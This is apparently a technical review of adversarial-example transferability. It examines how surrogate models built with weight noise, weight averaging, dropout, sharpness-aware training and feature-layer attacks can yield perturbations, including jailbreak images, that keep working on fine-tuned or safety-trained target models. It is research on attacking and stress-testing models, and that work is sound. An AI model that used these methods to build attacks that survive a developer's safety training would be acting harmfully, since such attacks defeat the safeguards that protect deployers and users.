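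The same paper has a better test of the learned Gaussian. Li and colleagues extended the attack by adding noise to the image as well as the weights, then compared isotropic with learned weight noise, training the surrogate further in both conditions. Learned noise raised the average from 65.47% to 75.20%. Together with the CIFAR-10 result, this suggests that learning the Gaussian adds roughly 4 to 10 points, which is far less than the headline figure but in the same direction.

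Sampling many versions of one network also did better than combining a few different designs. An ordinary attack on four architectures at once averaged 46.58% success on seven ImageNet targets, and a refined version reached 57.52%. The Bayesian attack reached 92.21% using ResNet-50 alone. This is consistent with the results for jailbreak images, where a few different models also made a poor ensemble.

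However, no single distribution suits every target. The extended attack's success rate fell from 75.20% to 13.33% on networks that had trained on adversarial examples. Much of this drop is expected because those networks resist attacks in general. But when Li and colleagues prepared the surrogate with much larger changes to its training images and no shifts to its weights, success rose to 22.72% on the resistant networks and fell to 47.43% on ordinary ones. An attacker who doesn't know how a company trained its model therefore can't tell which surrogate to prepare.

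### Averaging the weights into one model

Storing dozens of models is inconvenient, and weight averaging replaces them with one. This works to the extent that the averaged model behaves like the average of the models' behavior. Write each model's weights as $\theta_k=\bar\theta+d_k$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average and the deviations $d_k$ add up to zero. Let $f(\theta)$ be one of the model's outputs on a fixed input. A Taylor expansion around the average gives

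$$f(\theta_k)\approx f(\bar\theta)+\nabla f^\top d_k+\tfrac12\,d_k^\top H_f\,d_k,$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Averaging over the models removes the middle term, because the deviations cancel:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(\theta_k)\approx f(\bar\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H_fC),\qquad C=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_kd_k^\top.$$

The averaged model's output therefore matches the ensemble's mean output to first order and differs at second order. $C$ is the covariance of the models' weights, so the difference depends on how far apart the models are and how strongly the output curves in the directions that separate them.

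Suppose a network has two weights and outputs $\theta_1\theta_2x$. At $x=1$, models with weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both output 3, so their mean output is 3. Their averaged weights, (2, 2), give an output of 4. The second-order term is −1, which accounts for the whole gap. If the models were half as far from their average, with weights (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), the mean output would be 3.75 and the gap would be a quarter as large.

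Gubri and colleagues make the first-order argument for the input gradient, which is what an attack follows. The same expansion also applies to the attack loss. If $H$ is the Hessian of the attack loss at $\bar\theta$, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(x+\delta;\theta_k)\approx\ell(x+\delta;\bar\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HC).$$

With isotropic noise, $C = \sigma^2I$, and the curvature penalty becomes $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, as in random weight perturbation. Attacking saved models penalizes curvature mainly in the directions training moved the weights. Attacking the averaged model adds no curvature penalty, so the attack may find an input that works only at those exact weights.

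In the LGV results, the saved models gained 48 points over the original, and the averaged model kept 27 of them. Adding Gaussian noise to the averaged model recovered about 5 of the 21 points lost. Averaging lost 10.5 points on the target with the surrogate's own architecture and 26.6 on Inception v1, although a success rate of 95.4% on the first target leaves little room for a larger gap.

Those 27 points come from moving the surrogate to a better point in weight space. Under a high learning rate, the weights keep crossing a broad region of low loss, and each checkpoint lies partway up one side. Averaging the checkpoints cancels much of this movement. If the 40 checkpoints' deviations from the middle were independent, the averaged model would be about $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$ times closer to the middle than a typical checkpoint. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the real reduction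 is probably smaller. Averaging many noisy copies of the base model wouldn't have this effect, because the noise would cancel and leave the base model.

The middle of such a region is flatter. Gubri and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian of the training loss was 16,258 for the original network, 4,295 for individual saved models and 1,837 for their average. The random moves that raised the original network's loss by 6.67 raised the loss of individual saved models by only 1.12 and that of their average by 0.40. But individual saved models were weaker surrogates than the original network despite being flatter, so flatness alone doesn't explain LGV's success.

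Averaging might suit an attacker with siblings even better, because it can bring the surrogate closer to the target. Return to the made-up example in which every fine-tuned variant lies at distance 10 from the base model and any two displacements have a cosine of 0.5. The average of $K$ siblings then lies at distance

$$\sqrt{50+50/K}$$

from an unseen variant. One sibling is 10 away, no closer than the base model, but the average of two is 8.7 away and the average of eight is 7.5 away. A noisy copy is about 14.1 away.

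This calculation assumes the siblings moved partly in the same direction as the target. If the target's displacement is at right angles to theirs, the average of eight siblings is 12.5 from the target, and the attacker would do better with the untouched base model. Distance doesn't directly measure transfer, but the pattern resembles what Schaeffer and colleagues found when they attacked one, two and eight relatives, including the attack's failure on the one target that had trained differently. They attacked the models jointly and did not test an average of their weights.

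### Dropout as a cheap ensemble

Dropout can give a single model some of the variety that training provides. It switches off a random fraction $p$ of a layer's outputs on each run and multiplies the remaining ones by $1/(1-p)$ to compensate. Developers normally turn it off after training, but an attacker can leave it on so that every gradient comes from a slightly different network.

For a layer with weights $W$ and input $h$, dropout multiplies the outputs by a random vector $m$, which is the same as changing the weights:

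$$m\odot(Wh)=\big(\mathrm{diag}(m)\,W\big)h.$$

Each entry of $m$ has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. With $p=0.1$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of a third of the weight's size, close to the 0.3 that Wang and colleagues used for noise scaled to each layer. Unlike that noise, dropout applies the same multiplier to all the weights leading into one neuron, so it removes whole neurons, and it never reverses the sign of a weight.

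Nie and colleagues apply dropout to both feed-forward and attention layers and raise its maximum rate as the attack proceeds. On the six commercial models, removing dropout lowered the average success rate from 81.4% to 71.2%. Three other schedules reached only 72.7% to 75.8%, so most of the benefit depended on choosing the rates well, which is difficult for an attacker with no feedback from the target.

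In the LGV experiments, a similar trick randomly rescaled the network's skip connections, the paths that carry a signal around a layer, by up to 22%. Its average success rate was 33.6%, slightly above the 31.4% for Gaussian weight noise, but adding it to LGV lowered the average from 70.9% to 69.0%. Gubri and colleagues concluded that such tricks take little compute but are poor substitutes for sampling real weights. That seems fair for LGV, though an attacker who can't train the model further might reasonably prefer them to noise.

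### What the attacker needs, and which targets count

The methods differ in cost as much as in success. In the table, "separate" means that the target did not inherit the surrogate's weights.

| Source of the weights | What the attacker needs | Weight sets to store | Targets in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The base model | 1 | Separate classifiers; fine-tuned vision-language models |
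| Dropout | The base model | 1 | Separate commercial models |
| Siblings | Other models with the same starting weights | 1 per sibling | Siblings and later checkpoints |
| LGV's saved models | Task data and 10 epochs of training | 40 | Separate classifiers |
| Average of saved models | The same | 1 | Separate classifiers |
| Learned Gaussian | The same | 2 (means and variances) | Separate classifiers |

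For ResNet-50, the extra training and storage are modest. Ten epochs are about 8% of the 130 used to train the original network, and 40 sets of weights take up about 4 gigabytes. For a language model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, one set takes up 14 gigabytes and 40 take up 560. Training is a bigger obstacle than storage, because developers often don't release their training data, and ten passes over a pretraining dataset would take far too much compute anyway. An attacker would have to fine-tune on other data, as Tan and colleagues did to build their stronger attack on chat models. That attack is also some of the best evidence that real fine-tuned copies help against fine-tuned targets.

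The ranking of the classifier methods may not carry over to fine-tuned variants of the base model. When the target is a separately trained network, LGV loses little by moving away from its starting weights, because the target is far away regardless. A fine-tuned variant, however, is close to those starting weights. Suppose the variant is 10 away from the base model, and further training at a high learning rate moves the surrogate 20 away in a direction unrelated to the variant's fine-tuning. The surrogate is then about 22 away from the variant. The jailbreak images that stopped working after two more epochs suggest that this kind of distance matters. Siblings trained at ordinary learning rates carry less of this risk, since they stay about as close to the base model as the target does.

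## Does flatness explain the transfer, and can it guarantee it?

Adversarial examples often transfer better when some loss stays nearly the same under small changes to the weights or the input. Researchers call this flatness, and many think it explains the transfer. But the word covers three different properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

| What is flat | Quantity that should change little | Ways to achieve it |
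|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's training loss | $L(\theta_0+e)$, averaged over ordinary data | Train the surrogate differently, stop its training early, average its weights |
| The attack loss as the weights move | $\ell(x+\delta;\theta_0+e)$ at one altered input | Add noise to the weights during the attack, attack several related models |
| The attack loss as the input moves | $\ell(x+\delta+u;\theta_0)$ at one altered input | Add noise to the input during the attack, resize or shift the image |

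Survival depends most directly on whether the attack loss stays low as the weights change. A flat training loss doesn't ensure this. Suppose a model's score is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ with $\theta_2=1$, and $x_2$ is zero in all its training data. The training loss doesn't depend on $\theta_2$, so it is perfectly flat in that direction. An attacker who raises $x_2$ to 5 adds 5 to the score. If fine-tuning on new data changes $\theta_2$ to −1, the same change to the input subtracts 5, which the attacker couldn't have predicted from the training loss.

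### Surrogates with a flat training loss

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested whether a flatter training loss makes a better surrogate. Their main tool was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that other researchers had developed to improve accuracy on new data. Sharpness here means the largest rise in the training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights:

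$$\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+e)-L(\theta).$$

Finding this maximum exactly is impractical, so SAM approximates it with a single step up the gradient:

$$e_t=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert},\qquad\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t+e_t).$$

The method moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. Each training step takes two gradient computations instead of one.

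Earlier work had found that surrogates transfer better if their training stops early. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of ten targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they cut the learning rate at a different epoch, transfer peaked there instead, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. The curvature of the training loss, both in its sharpest direction and in total, fell abruptly at each cut. It then rose slowly as training continued and transfer declined.

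An older explanation for why early stopping improves transfer was that networks first learn robust features, which small input changes can't easily disrupt, and learn brittle ones later. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust or mostly brittle features. Transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked at about the same epochs and then fell, which the explanation doesn't predict.

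Surrogates trained with SAM outperformed early-stopped ones by up to 28.8 percentage points. An unusually large $\rho$ worked best. Networks trained this way were about as accurate on ordinary images as those trained normally, so better accuracy can't explain the gain.

Similar gradients, rather than flatness, might explain the transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compares surrogates on their smoothness and on how closely their input gradients match those of other models. Training methods that penalize large input gradients most reliably produced the smoothest models. SAM produced the best-matched gradients of the methods compared, excluding those methods and adversarial training. A SAM surrogate may transfer well because its gradients point in nearly the same direction as the target's, in which case the flat training loss could be a by-product.

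### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training generates altered images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It also tends to flatten the training loss, so if flatness helps transfer, networks trained this way should make good surrogates.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs this way, with a small budget of 2/255. They used four of these designs as surrogates to attack eight larger networks. Each surrogate and target came in two versions, one trained this way and one trained ordinarily. The attack altered 2,000 ImageNet images, each by up to 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

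| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinarily trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinarily trained | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially training the surrogate lowered accuracy by a further 6 points on ordinary targets and 35 points on adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained network are especially effective against others. The 13.16% figure somewhat exaggerates this effect, because most of the adversarially trained targets classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly.

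They attribute the result to shared features. Using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output, they found that an adversarially trained network recognized an ostrich by its head, body and legs, while the ordinary version of the same network relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts a bird's outline should fool more networks than one that disrupts a particular texture. Flatness and shared features both predict that adversarially trained surrogates will do better, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

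Attacks from ordinary surrogates also transferred strongly within a family, for example from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201. A fine-tuned variant should resemble its base model even more closely than these networks resemble each other, so adversarial training may help less when the target is fine-tuned.

As with LGV, the extra training would move the surrogate away from the weights that the target inherited. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) measured such movement in CLIP, a public model that relates images to text. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet moved the weights by 38% of their original length, and one form of adversarial training moved them by 47%. The adversarially trained model was farther from the base model but flatter, with about half the curvature in its sharpest direction. WiSE-FT, which averages fine-tuned weights with the base weights, moved them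 by only 8% but left the curvature almost as high as ordinary fine-tuning did. An attacker can therefore have a flatter surrogate or a closer one, and it is unclear which would work better against a fine-tuned variant.

### Flatness in the input

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples transfer less well when the surrogate's loss is jagged around the image. To improve transfer, they averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which smooths out the small bumps.

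They also found that transfer can be very lopsided. An iterative attack made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, but the same attack made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in only 15.9%. The similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the gap by itself. The gap could come from the smoothness of the surrogate's loss or from a difference in how easily the two targets are fooled.

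Flatness in the input may help against fine-tuning because some weight changes have the same effect as an input change. Take a layer with weights $W$ and input $h$. Changing the weights by $E$ changes the layer's output by $Eh$, and changing the input by $u$ changes it by $Wu$. If some $u$ satisfies

$$Wu=Eh,$$

the two changes look identical to the rest of the network, and an example that tolerates $u$ also tolerates $E$. This works exactly for one layer and one input. A change deep in the network may not correspond to any small change in the pixels, and the matching $u$ is different for every image.

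Sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the input also tend to occur together. If $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then

$$\nabla_W\ell=q\,h^\top,\qquad\nabla_h\ell=W^\top q.$$

The input gradient and the weight gradient both grow with $q$. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, found a correlation of 0.93 across images between the lengths of the two gradients. Making an attack less sensitive to the input may therefore also make it less sensitive to the weights.

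### Tuning the surrogate during the attack

Chen and colleagues tried to get both kinds of flatness at once. Their attack, Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), adjusts the surrogate's weights while it builds the perturbation. Write $L$ for the network's ordinary classification loss, which the attacker wants to be high on the altered image. The tuning tries to lower this loss on the altered and original images together:

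$$L_{\mathrm{AWT}}(\theta)=L(x+\delta_t;\theta)+L(x;\theta).$$

Each of the ten iterations works as follows:

1. Take a small step up the gradient of $L_{\mathrm{AWT}}$, to $\hat\theta=\theta_t+\beta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{AWT}}(\theta_t)$.
2. Compute the gradient there and use it to update the original weights, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{AWT}}(\hat\theta)$. This is nearly the same as a step of SAM.
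3. Draw 20 noisy copies of the altered image. For each copy, compute the input gradient, move the copy a short distance down that gradient, compute the gradient again and mix the two.
4. Average the results over the copies, add momentum, and update the perturbation to raise $L$ on the altered image.

The method restores the original weights at the end. It needs no extra training data, but each image requires 400 input gradients and 20 weight gradients.

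Unlike random weight perturbation, AWT keeps its weight changes from one iteration to the next. These changes lower $L$ on the altered image, which trains the surrogate to classify it correctly. The image perturbation has to keep working against a surrogate that has just been trained to resist it. This amounts to a very short adversarial training on one image, so AWT's success may not come from flatness.

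The table gives success rates in percent for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The middle column shows the better result from PGN and NCS, two attacks that seek flatness only in the input.

| Surrogate → target | Basic attack with momentum | Best attack for input flatness | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ViT-B/16 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-101 → ViT-B/16 | 18.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
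| ResNet-101 → Inception v4 | 36.6 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| Inception v3 → ViT-B/16 | 13.4 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-101 | 22.6 | 56.8 | 55.3 |

The stronger attacks achieved most of their improvement over the basic attack without weight tuning, although they also use many more gradient computations. Tuning the weights added between 0 and about 10 points in these cases. Chen and colleagues also added the tuning to simpler attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, it raised success from 43.3% to 48.5% for an attack that randomly resizes the image, and from 39.3% to 58.2% for one that rescales its pixel values. The tuning clearly helps, at least against separately trained networks, but Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned variants.

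Their theory is less convincing. They prove that for any sufficiently small weight change $e$, there is an input change $u$ such that

$$\lVert f_{\theta+e}(x)-f_\theta(x+u)\rVert\le\gamma,$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\gamma$ is small. This seems to justify using input changes in place of unknown weight changes. The proof splits the difference into two parts. The change from $f_{\theta+e}(x)$ to $f_\theta(x)$ is small because the weights have hardly moved, and the change from $f_\theta(x)$ to $f_\theta(x+u)$ is small because the input has hardly moved. But with $u=0$, the second part disappears and the bound gets tighter. The proof therefore shows only that a tiny weight change has a tiny effect, which is true of any continuous network and doesn't help with the displacements that fine-tuning produces.

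Their most relevant measurement is a score for how much weight noise changes the surrogate's output on an adversarial image:

$$T=\mathbb E\,\lVert f_{\theta_0+e}(x+\delta)-f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\rVert.$$

Among 100 images made on ResNet-50, those with lower scores had a larger effect on VGG-16, with a correlation of −0.64. This is some evidence that stability under weight changes predicts which images transfer better. However, the scores were computed with a noise level of 0.05, and in the LGV experiments noise of about 0.02 was enough to reduce a ResNet-50 to chance accuracy. The score may therefore partly reflect how large the surrogate's outputs were before the noise was added.

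The score also does not rank the attacks correctly. At a noise level of 0.001, the basic momentum attack had a score of 0.193 and PGN a worse score of 0.224, yet PGN succeeded about four times as often on ViT-B/16. Chen and colleagues attribute this to using only ten noise draws. PGN may also transfer well for reasons that have little to do with stability under weight changes.

### Random noise or the worst case

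Instead of the average attack loss over random noise, an attacker could lower the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the base model:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}\ell(x+\delta;\theta_0+e).$$

For small $\rho$, the inner maximum is about $\ell(\theta_0)+\rho\lVert g\rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the weights. Worst-case noise therefore penalizes the size of this gradient, while random noise penalizes the trace of the loss's Hessian. Penalizing the gradient could help the attack survive safety training, which tends to move the weights in a direction that increases the attack loss.

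The drawback is that it can cover only a short distance. A worst-case step of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\rho\lVert g\rVert$, while random noise of the same length typically changes it by only $\rho\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d$. With 100 million weights, a worst-case step of length 0.001 therefore has about the same first-order effect as random noise of length 10. A worst-case step of length 10 would probably ruin the surrogate.

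In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of noise for training networks, not attacking them. They wanted networks that still work on analog chips, which store weights imprecisely. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with either random weight noise or SAM, then measured its accuracy with random noise in the weights. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, over all the training settings they tried with a constant noise strength. The noise is relative to the size of the weights.

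| Noise during the test | Ordinary training | Random noise in training | Worst-case noise (SAM) in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.65 | 79.12 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.26 | 76.82 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 71.04 | 66.51 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 61.36 | 53.61 |

SAM did best when the noise was small, but clearly worse than training with random noise when it was large. A larger $\rho$ didn't help; at $\rho=0.8$, accuracy under the strongest noise fell to 19.02%, well below that of ordinary training. Jacobson and colleagues found that a large $\rho$ quickly drives the network into a very flat region with tiny gradients, so training stalls before the loss gets low. Increasing the noise gradually from zero reduced the problem and raised accuracy under the strongest noise to 60.24% for SAM and 65.27% for random noise.

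These results apply only loosely to attacks. An attacker optimizes an input while the base weights stay fixed, so the attack can't get stuck in a flat region of weight space. But the worst-case copy of the surrogate could be so damaged that its input gradient is useless, and starting with weak noise might help. Jacobson and colleagues also found that random noise worked best when it was stronger in training than in the test, though the benefit ranged from negligible for the weakest noise to about 2 points for the strongest. An attacker might also benefit from noise slightly larger than the expected displacement, as long as the surrogate still works.

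### Rescaling and other objections

One long-standing objection to flatness is that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness but not what the network does. Take a network with two weights and the output $w_1w_2x$, and train it to output 1 when $x=1$, with the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both do this perfectly and give the same output for every other $x$. At any such solution, the Hessian has the trace

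$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=w_1^2+w_2^2,$$

which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second. By this measure, one is 50 times as sharp as the other, although they are the same function.

Scaled noise removes the difference. If weight $i$ gets noise with standard deviation $\sigma\lvert w_i\rvert$, the trace in the penalty becomes

$$w_1^2H_{11}+w_2^2H_{22}=2w_1^2w_2^2=2$$

for both networks. Jacobson and colleagues scale their noise partly for this reason.

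The objection is serious for transfer between separately trained networks. Both versions have the same input gradients, so an ordinary attack produces the same perturbation on each, and that perturbation transfers equally well. Unscaled sharpness therefore can't explain why one network is a better surrogate than another.

It has less force when the target is a fine-tuned variant, because the company starts from the same weights that the attacker holds, and those weights determine how fine-tuning changes the model. Suppose new data call for a different output, and let $r$ be the derivative of the new loss with respect to the output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output by about

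$$-\eta r\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The sharper network's output therefore changes 50 times as much. With Adam, a common training method that at first moves every weight by about the same amount, the sharper network's output changes about five times as much. The two networks compute the same function until they are fine-tuned, so unscaled sharpness can matter to an attack that has to survive fine-tuning.

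The effect of flatness is also hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changes with it. SAM, early stopping and adversarial training all regularize the network, limiting how closely it fits its training data, and they change which features it learns. Gubri and colleagues partly address this problem. All seven sharpness-reducing training methods they tried improved transfer, but stronger weight decay, another common regularizer, made it worse, so regularization alone doesn't account for the gains.

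Still, cutting the learning rate both lowers sharpness and lets the weights settle nearer the middle of a valley. The second effect may be the main reason the surrogate improves, as with LGV's averaged model. LGV's individual checkpoints also count against a flat training loss as the explanation, because they were flatter than the original network but weaker surrogates.

Fine-tuned variants allow a cleaner test. Researchers could make many perturbations on a single base model, all with about the same attack loss there, then measure how strongly each one's loss reacts to weight noise and count how many real variants it fools. Because all the perturbations would come from the same surrogate, differences in surrogate training couldn't affect the comparison. Chen and colleagues measured a related correlation, but their target had a different architecture and they did not match the images by attack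 loss.

### How far a guarantee reaches

Even if flatness helps on average, an attacker might want proof that a particular input will survive. Randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that a model's output is stable, gives one. Suppose a fixed adversarial input succeeds with probability $p$ on copies of the base model with noise $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$. With the same noise around the fine-tuned weights $\theta_0+\Delta$, it succeeds with probability at least

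$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$.

The weights on which the input succeeds form a region of weight space that contains a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Among all regions with that share, the one that loses the most when the center moves by $\Delta$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\Delta$. To contain a share $p$, that region must have its boundary $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $\theta_0$. Moving straight toward the boundary by $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ leaves a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\Delta\rVert$, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the formula. The real region may have a different shape, but it can't lose more than this.

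The guarantee holds for any architecture, but only for very small weight changes. With $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33, so at $\sigma=0.001$ the bound stays above one half only if $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is below about 0.0023. A single step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 can move each of 100 million weights by about 0.00001, which makes $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ about 0.1, so fine-tuning could leave the guaranteed region on its first step.

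More testing extends the range only slowly. If the input succeeds on all 1,000 noisy copies, the attacker can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.997, which gives a range of about 0.0027. If it succeeds on all of a million copies, the range is still only 0.0045.

Increasing $\sigma$ extends the range proportionally, but the noise soon destroys the model. Covering even the 8% displacement of WiSE-FT would require a $\sigma$ of about 3.4% of the length of the weight vector, with noise added to each weight separately. For a model with 100 million weights, the noise vector would be about 340 times as long as the weight vector.

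The range is short because the guarantee covers the worst possible direction. If the boundary is flat, as in the derivation, but the displacement has length 10 and a cosine of 0.0001 with the direction toward the boundary, which is typical for a random direction, the model moves only 0.001 toward the boundary and the success rate falls from 99% to about 91%. With a cosine of 0.01, as safety training might have, the model moves 0.1 and the attack practically always fails. To rule out this failure, the attacker would need to know the direction of fine-tuning, but the formula uses only its length.

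The guarantee also covers only the average over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, whereas the attacker needs the input to work on the model the company runs, which has no added noise. An input could succeed on 99% of the noisy copies and still fail on the exact weights the company uses.

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same mathematics to watermarking, which suits it better. The watermark helps an owner prove that someone has copied a model. The owner trains the model to give chosen labels, usually wrong ones, to a secret set of trigger images. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same labels.

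The certificate gives a lower bound on the median accuracy on the trigger images over noisy copies of the model. If someone moves the weights by less than $\epsilon$, this median can't fall below the original $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ quantile of accuracy. For $\epsilon=\sigma$, that is about the 16th percentile. So if 84% of the noisy copies initially label at least 90% of the trigger images as intended, the median will still be at least 90% after any weight change smaller than $\sigma$.

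The owner has two advantages over an attacker. First, the owner can train the base model to tolerate noise in its weights, while an attacker has to find an input that works on the weights as they are. Bansal and colleagues train the model on the trigger images with up to 100 noise draws at a time, and raise $\sigma$ gradually from 0 to 1. At the same $p$, a $\sigma$ of 1 gives a range 1,000 times as long as a $\sigma$ of 0.001. Second, the certificate requires adding noise to the suspect model's weights. The owner can ask to inspect the model and do this, but an attacker who can only submit inputs to a company's model can't.

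In their experiments, the watermark also withstood removal better than earlier watermarks when they tested the model without noise, where the certificate doesn't apply. Training with more steps or a higher learning rate removed it faster and moved the weights farther. An adversarial input made with weight noise may similarly survive fine-tuning far outside the range where anyone can prove that it will.

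An attacker can get assurance about exact weights more easily by fine-tuning some copies of the base model and not using them to create the adversarial input. If the finished input works on all of 100 such copies, the attacker can be 95% confident that it works on at least 97% of models made in the same way. This requires no assumption about flatness or distance, but it applies to a company's model only if the company fine-tuned it in much the same way.

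## What works without modelling the fine-tuned weights?

Some attacks disrupt features inside the network that fine-tuning is likely to leave unchanged, rather than simulating the fine-tuned weights. An image model retrained to recognize aircraft still relies on the edges and textures that its early layers detect, so a perturbation that disrupts those features may keep working however much the later layers change.

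Write $h_k(x;\theta)$ for the output of layer $k$. A typical feature attack solves

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ D\big(h_k(x+\delta;\theta_0),\,h_k(x;\theta_0)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of features are. The attack ignores the base model's final output, so it can still work when the company has replaced the output layer.

### Why early layers matter

Only the first $k$ layers determine the activation $h_k$. If fine-tuning leaves those layers unchanged, the perturbation changes $h_k$ in the fine-tuned model exactly as it did in the base model, and only the effect on later layers is uncertain. Attacks on earlier layers therefore need fewer layers to stay roughly the same, from one for an attack on layer 1 to twelve for an attack on layer 12.

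A change to an early layer can therefore greatly weaken the attack. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of four pixels, with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. The attacker can raise the neuron's output by $4\varepsilon$ by moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction. If fine-tuning shrinks the last two weights to 0.5 and −0.5, the same perturbation raises the output by only $3\varepsilon$. If fine-tuning instead changes them to −1 and 1, the effects of the four pixel changes cancel, and the neuron sends the same output to later layers as it would without the attack.

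In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong measured how far fine-tuning moved each layer of three image models, and found that later layers moved further. For the two convolutional networks, this may partly reflect layer size, because the measure was the length of each layer's whole change. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 9,408 weights and one of its late layers has about 2.4 million, so if every weight moved by the same amount, the late layer's change would be nearly 16 times as long. The pattern is more convincing in the third model, a vision transformer, because its main layers are all the same size.

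### Raising the first layer's activations

Ban and Dong used this finding to make the universal perturbations known as PAP. Their basic objective is simply to make the first layer respond as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb E_x\,\lVert h_1(x+\delta;\theta_0)\rVert^2.$$

The extra activation masks the useful features. An improved version also requires the perturbation to produce a strong response when it is added to random noise instead of a photo. This requirement keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the pretraining images, and it raised success by about 4 points on average.

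With a limit of about 13/255 per pixel, the improved attack caused average error rates of 72.20% on variants of a ResNet-101, 77.80% on variants of a ResNet-50 and 95.30% on variants of the transformer. The best competing attacks reached 59.34%, 69.28% and 77.69%. These rates include mistakes that the classifiers make on clean images. Ban and Dong also reported the best of four optimization stages, and an attacker without feedback couldn't tell which stage that was. The rates varied widely across the ten tasks, from 11.40% to 94.99% on the ResNet-101.

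The attack was much weaker on the base model's own task. Without the random-noise images, it fooled the ResNet-101 on 37.44% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 94.62% for the strongest ordinary universal attack. On the fine-tuned variants it did better than the ordinary attack, with a fooling rate of 66.95% against 59.39%. Ban and Dong explain this by comparing gradients across images. The average cosine similarity between two images' gradients was 0.61 for their attack and close to zero for the ordinary one. If nearly all ImageNet pictures push the perturbation in a similar direction, that direction will probably also suit pictures of aircraft or pets.

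This explanation is plausible, but it concerns new images, not new weights. The experiments changed both at once, so some of the advantage may have little to do with fine-tuning.

In the same paper, longer fine-tuning on STL10, a dataset of ten object classes, made a model more vulnerable. Accuracy on attacked images fell from 55.02% after five epochs to 28.96% when the model converged, around epoch 19, while clean accuracy rose by only 1.63 points. Perhaps the later layers had come to rely more on the features that the perturbation disrupts.

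### Is the first layer always the right one?

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, attacked the encoder's final features instead. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a small network to produce one perturbation for all images by minimizing

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}-5\,\lVert H(x+\delta)-H(x)\rVert_2+\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The term $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is low when the altered image's features resemble those of other images more than those of the original. The filter $H$ keeps only fine detail, so the second term favours changes to texture, which image classifiers rely on heavily. The last term keeps the perturbation small.

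AdvEncoder doesn't need the pretraining data. Using CIFAR-10 images to attack six encoders pretrained on ImageNet, it reached success rates of 53% to 62% on STL10, compared with 31% to 54% for the improved PAP attack. A visible patch covering 3% of the image reached 82% to 91%.

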